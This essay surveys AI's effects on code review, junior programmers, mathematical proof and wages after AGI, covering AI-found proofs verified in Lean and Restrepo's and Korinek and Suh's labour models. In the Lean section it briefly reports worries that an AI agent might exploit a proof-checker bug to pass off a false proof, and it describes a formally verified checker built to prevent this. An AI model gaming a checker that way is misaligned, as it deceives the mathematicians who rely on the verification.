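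That finding applies to the tools in use when the data were collected, and an agent that could also review and release code would change it. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer thinks AI can remove such obstacles where the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They treat this as further evidence that the gains shrink before they reach users. But limited demand may explain the result better than slow reviewers do, since people have limited time to spend on their phones and faster code review would not give them more. If so, phone apps may already resemble cotton cloth in the twentieth century, when further improvements in machinery put weavers out of work.

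### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

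Some of that rise may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.5 times. The true effect is probably between the two figures, because this comparison excludes the effect of better models and automated reviewers, which reached the whole company at once. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive developers may have used the tools more.

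The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised their output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant.

Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, which gave each reviewer about twice as many. The company turned to AI for help. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. Many human reviews were also brief, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer left a written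 comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

The reviewers may have been adding more than the reversals suggest, because reversals count only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. They would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code like the split warning, which causes trouble only when someone changes it later. The company may also have let the safest changes through without human review. To find out what reviewers add, it could have randomly assigned similar changes to human and AI review and followed them for a year or two.

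Cost gives firms a reason to skip human review even when the review still improves the code. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each pull request, the review costs $25, which is more than the AI tool. If a serious fault costs $2,500, the review pays for itself only if the reviewer finds at least one serious fault per hundred pull requests that the automatic reviewer missed. A reviewer who finds one per two hundred is economically redundant but not technically redundant, because they still catch faults that the automatic reviewer misses.

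### Does anyone still read the code?

Other studies also find less human review where AI does more of the writing, but they disagree about whether AI is the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, the rate was below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so these contributors may have tended to skip review anyway.

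*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, even though projects are usually more cautious with newcomers.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) gives a reason not to blame the agents for all of this. Among 669 developers, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived in their projects. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, although these developers may have used AI in ways the projects' records don't show. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code somewhat more and wrote pull request descriptions that were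 77% longer.

These findings and Chen and Stratton's longer reviews can both occur at the same firm, though they seem to conflict. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, even as more and more pull requests had no human reviewer. Programmers appear to read some of the agents' work closely and leave the rest to software. That is sensible if they can tell which changes are risky, but an agent's most serious mistake may be in a change that looks routine. No program can check whether a piece of software does what its customer had in mind, although a computer can check every step of a finished mathematical proof.

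### Fewer young programmers

Most of the people in these studies already had jobs. The best-known evidence about people trying to get one comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people in their early twenties fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm. An update in November 2025 put this relative decline at 16%.

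Other economists doubt that AI was the main cause. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started to fall that spring, months before ChatGPT came out. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied eleven occupations in Denmark, including software development, and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours.

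Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared people within the same firm, which answers part of the objection, because a firm that cut all its staff equally would not produce their result. But higher interest rates don't necessarily affect everyone in a firm equally. For example, a company that cancels new projects needs fewer junior developers but still needs as many receptionists.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the early part of the decline to agents. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the large gains came in early 2026, more than three years after young developers' employment peaked. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but that would be a different effect from AI doing it. The Danish study covers a period before most autonomous agents, so it can't rule out an effect now.

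Students are behaving as if the threat were real. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, a Business Standard report from October 2026, cites National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in a year and 18% over two years, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The figures reflect students' expectations, and many students will have read the same news stories about vanishing entry-level jobs. They could be wrong, like doctors who avoided radiology in 2016 for fear of automation. Either way, fewer graduates will be looking for programming jobs around 2030.

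### Learning with an assistant

A junior programmer's work has always been partly training, because juniors learn how programs fail by making mistakes in the simple code they write for the firm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI interferes with this learning in an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

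The engineers who used AI scored 50% on average, while those who didn't scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some people used the assistant and still learned. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, did much better on the quiz than those who let it do the work. The researchers did not assign these habits at random, so more curious engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the assistant was a chatbot that answered questions, not an agent that completes the whole job. An agent gives a junior even less reason to look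 at the code, so the loss of learning could well be larger, but the researchers did not test this.

The result matters more for a firm that relies on programmers to review code than for one that relies on them to write it. A reviewer has to find faults in code that someone else wrote and that appears to work, and the AI users had learned least about debugging. This is Bainbridge's problem of the second generation. Today's senior reviewers learned by writing code for years, and they can check an agent's work partly because they have made the same mistakes.

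A shortage of reviewers would take years to appear. A firm with 100 senior programmers might lose 5 a year and replace them with 5 juniors who have each finished five years of training. If it stops hiring juniors at the end of 2026, it will still have 100 seniors at the end of 2031, because those already in training will continue to qualify. The number will then fall by 5 a year, to 50 by the end of 2041. If agents need half as much checking by then, the firm will have saved the cost of training people it did not need. But if agents need as much checking as before, the firm will have too few reviewers, and training the first replacement will take five years.

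The firm could hire seniors from its competitors in the meantime, which would solve its own problem without adding to the total number of seniors. A firm that trains juniors may then lose them just as they become useful, so it has less reason to train any.

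## Mathematicians in 2026

Computers could already check proofs before 2026, but this hardly threatened mathematicians while people still had to find the proofs. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described mathematicians using AI to prove new results, though none ranked among the field's greatest breakthroughs. By early December, AI had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science.

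### From most human guidance to least

Human guidance seems to have mattered most in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. This implies that the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a number is about as accurate as it could be.

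*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work, which ran from 6 October to 16 November. The proof adapts a method that had already settled a similar question about curves. That method relies on polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating such a polynomial, and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Even so, Quanta judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed its human guide's expertise.

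That is hard to confirm without knowing what Claude would have done alone. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude could not resolve the hypothesis and produced a smaller result instead. But Claude may have had less time or been a weaker model then, so we can't infer from that failure how much Alpöge added.

With the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, the mathematician's main contribution came after the proof. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is included, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average across certain families of number systems. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Google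 DeepMind's agents proved one case of this prediction, that in systems built from the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's version of 1.

Carlo Pagano, who wrote his doctorate under Lenstra, "steered the system", according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives a more detailed account based on the paper itself. The agents first greatly improved a 26-year-old bound on the average, then proved that the average stays below some fixed number. The research team pushed them to find the exact value, and they did. Pagano understood the argument well enough to identify its central idea only after this result. He turned that idea into a method for every odd prime, not just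 5, and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove several more results.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of its data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have since gone through and understood the proof.

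People contributed least to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

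We can't tell from this order which proofs needed a person. Alpöge may have given more guidance because his problem was harder, or because he wanted to work on it. *Mathematics of the Future*, by the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), also warns that successes alone don't reveal how many attempts failed or how much guidance the successful ones took. But at least some important results now need very little guidance. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof also wrote six papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt. One of them gives a faster proven method of factoring whole numbers, improving on a record from 1992.

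### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann, Aaronson–Ambainis and 3-SAT results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind reports a Lean proof of its Cohen–Lenstra result too, but according to Faisal, it had not published the code as of 5 December. An ordinary published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against those rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it.

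Few mathematicians would have believed Alpöge without Lean. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. The code was 17 million lines long and had no comments. A referee reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check it.

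The day after the announcement, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests the proof passed: the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, the code compiled, the theorem it proved matched that statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

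Referees are technically redundant for confirming that a formal proof is correct, since Lean can do this without them and more reliably. Journals may still want them to judge whether the proof is interesting. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Three of these papers have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

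Mathematicians then have to trust the checker instead of the referee. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner responded by building a checker, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. His checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

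Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural number. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts this statement, though it will reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because an AI could prove the wrong theorem and the proof would pass every check.

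A mathematician who knows Lean would spot Buzzard's example at once, but some statements are much longer. In October the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

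The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because experts had already checked its statement in Mathlib. Once experts approve a definition, every later proof can use it, so the amount of checking depends on how many new concepts mathematicians need, and many more proofs about familiar concepts would add little. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

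Writing formal proofs is no longer a secure job for people either. Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's AI had finished formalising Fermat's Last Theorem before the project he was leading did.

### What Thurston thought mathematicians produce

Alpöge and Claude also drafted their proof in ordinary prose, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. A formal version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks that confirmed it. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but shortening the program did not explain the proof.

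The American mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding. His example was the four-colour theorem, the statement that four colours are enough for any flat map, which a computer helped to prove in 1976. Thurston thought that mathematicians who were unhappy with that proof had little doubt that it was correct, but wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

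Early in his career he also solved many problems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb the proofs, and other mathematicians left the subject as a result. His papers were hard to learn from and gave people little reason to join in, though he thought the subject still had open questions. He later put more effort into helping others understand his way of thinking. In October 2026 Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, had a similar reaction to OpenAI's papers. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said, as quoted in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026).

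Some people on social media suspect that mathematicians started saying understanding matters only once machines could prove theorems. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard concedes that a few years ago many would have agreed that the top prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. But he thinks the suspicion is unfair, because prize-winning proofs also brought new understanding. He cites an example from Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, about elliptic curves, which are equations whose rank measures how rich their set of solutions is. The people who found a curve of rank 29 gave a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said "we didn't *learn* anything really" from them.

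Not every mathematician shares Thurston's priorities. Hales values mathematics mainly for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and Lean can supply both without anyone understanding the proof. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproven assumption, even if nobody ever masters Alpöge's argument.

### Choosing questions and explaining answers

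Pagano's work is the best evidence among these cases that human understanding still improves what AI produces. His general method led the agents to results they had not reached on their own. But 新智元 reports that a second AI system, Aletheia2, helped people understand the proof and formulate that method. Since AI helped with even this part of the work, the partnership may be temporary, as teams of humans and engines were in chess.

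Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to keep deciding which questions matter, interpreting AI's results and passing on mathematical culture, even if people no longer make much difference to research itself. They accept that AI may eventually become better than people at choosing questions too. They also want universities to give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations in hiring, because a published paper no longer shows what its author can do.

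Explanation may not remain a human job for long either. One commentator, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, predicted that people would eventually write readable versions of OpenAI's proofs. But he also said that a colleague had got a better-written version of one of the papers from Claude. This is consistent with Thurston's argument. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, people must learn it, but a machine could teach them.

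In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, the computer scientist Reingold (2026) tells senior colleagues to stop hoping that small adjustments will let their work continue much as before, a hope he calls "a close cousin of denial". One of his examples is getting AI companies to pause. A group of senior mathematicians had just asked those companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models. Scholze has gone further than that request and refuses to use AI at all.

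Kirwin Hampshire, a self-described "embryonic" mathematician, doubts that anyone will pay for the work AI leaves to people. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026), he considers the suggestion that people could appraise, present and enjoy proofs that AI has found. He replies that mathematicians also teach and review papers, but their employers expect good theorems in return. He thinks a few older mathematicians might keep their posts, while people like him would do mathematics in the evenings.

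Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful about jobs. They expect that students will still want human teachers, and point out that donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics, so universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. An endowment could therefore keep a mathematician employed even if AI no longer needed human help with research.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. According to Quanta, a new preprint server called Hexagon requires a person to take responsibility for every paper and to disclose how much of it they understand. This institutional requirement is mild, since a contributor can apparently meet it by admitting to understanding very little.

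## Working horses and an economy in which machines can do all work

People who lost their work to a loom or an automatic exchange could look for another job, but working horses could not. For most of the nineteenth century, though, new technology seemed to do horses no harm. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Farms still needed them, and growing towns used them to pull carriages and omnibuses.

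The internal combustion engine could do the work of horses. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the American horse population at 27.3 million in 1920 and the number of horses and mules on farms at about 3 million in 1960. The two figures don't cover quite the same animals, but the fall was close to nine tenths on any reasonable count. Farmers switched gradually over those forty years. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1954, when they still had 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

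In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses had when tractors arrived. He had warned in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that rising output per worker should not reassure workers, because if the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, each horse appears to become more productive. By the same measure, telephone operators become more productive as the company dismisses them, and their productivity is infinite once none are left.

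The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, according to figures from Gregory Clark quoted in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008). Clark observed that a low enough wage would have kept all of them employed, but that it "did not pay for their feed". If a tractor can plough an acre for $1, a horse that ploughs one acre a day earns its owner at most $1 a day, and the owner loses money if its oats cost $2 a day. Hand weavers' pay was limited in a similar way, but they could decide to work longer for less, whereas the farmer decided whether to keep the horse.

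A standard argument holds that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the money they save, and that spending creates work for anyone the machines displaced. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* objects that nothing in this argument is specific to people, so someone in 1900 could have used it equally well to show that horses' work would always be worth the cost of keeping them.

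### How people differ from horses

Leontief did not think the comparison was exact. He wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He hoped voters would choose shorter hours, with government support for family incomes. The American working week in manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but had hardly changed since.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can own property and can revolt. Someone with shares in a robot company has an income even if nobody will pay for their labour. Alaska already pays most of its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2014 the dividend was $1,884 each. But the poorer half of the population has seldom owned much more than 5% of a country's wealth. Most people would therefore need to vote themselves a share of the machines, preferably before the loss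 of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson worries about.

People can also retrain. Albrecht notes that horses basically had one job, whereas workers can move into new trades as customers' spending shifts. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on physical goods. Today about two thirds goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of the value they help to produce. This is good evidence about machines that can do some kinds of work, but weaker evidence about machines that can do every kind, because those machines could also do a retrained worker's new job.

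Finally, people, unlike horses, buy what the economy produces. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that even unlimited wants don't guarantee jobs. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but horses still lost their work. A firm also can't profit by employing people just so that they can afford its products, since it would get back at most what it had paid them, and it would do better to sell to people who own machines.

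### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer the fear of universal automation with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine and a person can each make bread or wine:

| | Loaves per hour | Bottles per hour | Loaves given up for each bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The machine is far better at making both bread and wine. But its owner gives up 3 loaves for every bottle it makes, while the person gives up only 2, so the person has a comparative advantage in wine. If she sells her wine for 2.5 loaves a bottle, she earns 2.5 loaves an hour instead of the 2 she could bake. The machine's owner saves half a loaf on each bottle bought from her. Both gain, even though the machine makes wine 20 times as fast as she does.

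A machine ten times as fast at both tasks would not reduce her pay, because its owner would still give up 3 loaves for each bottle it made. A machine that improved only at winemaking would be worse for her. If it could make 30 bottles an hour, its owner would give up only 2 loaves for each, and she would gain nothing from the trade.

The principle guarantees that trade leaves her at least as well off as she would be without it, but not that she can live on what she earns. Suppose she works ten hours a day, needs 12 loaves a day to live and rents her field for 5. After rent, baking for herself leaves her 15 loaves and selling wine leaves her 20. If demand for data centre land then raises her rent to 20 loaves, baking leaves her nothing and wine leaves her 5. She still gains from trade, but she can't feed herself. If she owned the field, she could let it for 20 loaves a day and stop working.

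Working horses were in the same position as the tenant because they owned no pasture. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) credits Clark with using horses to show that economists had overstated how much comparative advantage can help workers.

### Restrepo's economy of people and compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most detailed account of pay in an economy in which machines can do all work. Restrepo assumes that engineers have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning they know how to do every kind of valuable work with compute, and that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

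For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the work people do, Q is the compute firms use for that work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work (κ in Autor's additive formula). If α is 10, then 3 workers and 50 units of compute do 3 + 50/10 = 8 units of work. Before AGI, α is infinite for work that nobody knows how to automate. After AGI, it is finite for all work, though it may be very large.

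Restrepo includes physical work by letting Q stand for energy as well as computation, and by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery the work requires. He also includes social work, arguing that although a patient might prefer a human therapist, enough compute could provide the equivalent of a team of the world's best therapists, available at any hour. If so, the human touch makes α larger but still finite.

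He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

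In the long run, compute takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that machines make all the bread, people make all the wine, and customers want three loaves with every bottle. A thousand people make 1,000 bottles an hour, and the machines bake 3,000 loaves. If compute grows a thousandfold, the machines can bake 3 million loaves an hour, but the people still make only 1,000 bottles. Wine would then become so expensive that the machines' owners would earn more by moving some machines into winemaking. The same happens with any bottleneck that people alone supply, because the number of people doesn't grow as fast as compute.

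Restrepo argues that Ricardo's principle requires only one of the two sides to specialise, so the machines need not make only bread. When one side is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which they trade. The winemaker would then get 3 loaves a bottle. That is the most the machines' owner would pay, because an hour of the winemaker's work frees a machine for three minutes, in which it can bake 3 loaves.

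### Why pay stops following output

Once compute does some of every kind of work, every worker is worth the compute that she frees for other uses. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output takes the additive form that Autor used:

Y = A × (Q + αL)

Q and L are now totals for the whole economy, and A is again the productivity of compute. The formula is a plain sum because αL converts people into compute, and Restrepo assumes that doubling all resources doubles output. It doesn't matter how the economy combined people and machines before. In a competitive market each worker earns

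wage = A × α

and the share of income that goes to labour is

labour share = αL / (Q + αL)

People who can do several kinds of work will earn the most from the one with the highest α, meaning the one that would take the most compute to replace. If replacing someone's bookkeeping would take 2 units of compute and replacing their care for small children would take 50, they will earn 25 times as much from looking after children.

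Suppose that the economy has 100 workers, that α is 10 for each of them and that A is 1. The table shows what happens as compute grows a hundredfold:

| Compute | Total output | Pay per worker | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but labour's share of income has gone from 50% to 1%. The last column explains the title of Restrepo's paper. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

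Pay can also fall if α falls. If engineers halve the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper and nothing else changes, bookkeepers' pay drops from 10 to about 5, unless they can move to work that remains harder to replicate. But if α halved for every kind of work at once, each unit of compute would also produce twice as much, so A would double, pay would stay at 10, and only the labour share would fall further. Workers therefore have more reason to fear progress in automating their own occupation than progress in automating all work.

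The limit on pay also applies to supplementary work. If replacing a waiter would take $30 worth of compute an hour, a restaurant would keep him only if he earned less than that. Restrepo thinks people might still do much of today's work under this limit, because compute would have more valuable uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports this as the paper's main argument, but Restrepo presents it only as an "intriguing possibility".

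Pay grows faster in an extension of the model in which compute also does scientific research. The resulting improvements in technology raise the output of both compute and people, so wages rise too. Restrepo's formulas imply, for example, that if compute grows by 20% a year and technology improves by 10%, output grows by about 30% and wages by about 10%. The labour share still shrinks towards zero, even though workers become richer every year.

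By Restrepo's own figures, the end point is a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By that rough measure, today's computers match at most 100,000 people. He also cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the distant future, which would make the brainpower of eight billion people negligible by comparison.

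Restrepo argues that AGI makes labour "replicable", at a cost, rather than redundant, and that people still earn a wage because their work saves scarce compute. This distinction is important, but on its own it would not have helped working horses, whose work was also replicable and still saved some fuel. Workers' prospects depend on whether the wage is enough to live on.

### How far wages could fall

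Restrepo answers that if the economy is efficient, total pay after AGI will be no lower than before. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they had produced before it existed, they would earn at least their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already be adding at least as much where they are. By the same reasoning, the winemaker gets at least what she could bake for herself.

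In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy in which compute does no work. But today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, and they could lose from the next step even if they remained better off than people who had none. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would receive the full value of what they add if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power.

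The first of these doubts fits a model in which wages do collapse. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and let machines take on harder tasks as technology advances. Each advance has two effects on pay. It raises total output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also sends displaced workers into those tasks, where they compete with the people already there. The first effect is stronger initially, but the second becomes stronger later.

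People lose their scarcity before machines can do everything. In the model this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital, meaning machines of all kinds, and L is the amount of labour, in units that do equal work. With 10 units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have dropped by about 85%. Doubling the capital would raise the threshold to 20/21, or about 95%. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the building of machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

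| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

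With the values they use, the wage falls by nearly two thirds in both AGI scenarios, from about 1.4 to 0.5, and stays there while output grows by 18% a year. But 0.5 is also what the wage would be if machines could do nothing, so Restrepo's guarantee holds in this model even though workers lose most of their pay. His result guarantees a minimum that could be far below what people earn now.

Like Restrepo, Korinek and Suh do not say what a person needs to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimates that wages have about a 33% chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. These can only be educated guesses, because they depend on how fast machines improve and whether anything else becomes scarce.

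Scarce materials are the more serious threat to Restrepo's minimum. Thompson and colleagues point out that rare earth minerals, for example, may limit growth however much compute there is. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in that case, because the zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone else for land and minerals. He expects AGI to increase their supply, and he argues that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That increase would benefit the winemaker who owns her field, but it would not keep the tenant from going hungry.

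Korinek and Suh find that even a modest role for a fixed resource, such as minerals, changes their most optimistic scenario, business as usual. If 10% of income goes to the resource's owners, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The stock of machines grows more slowly because each new machine has less material to work with, while automation continues.

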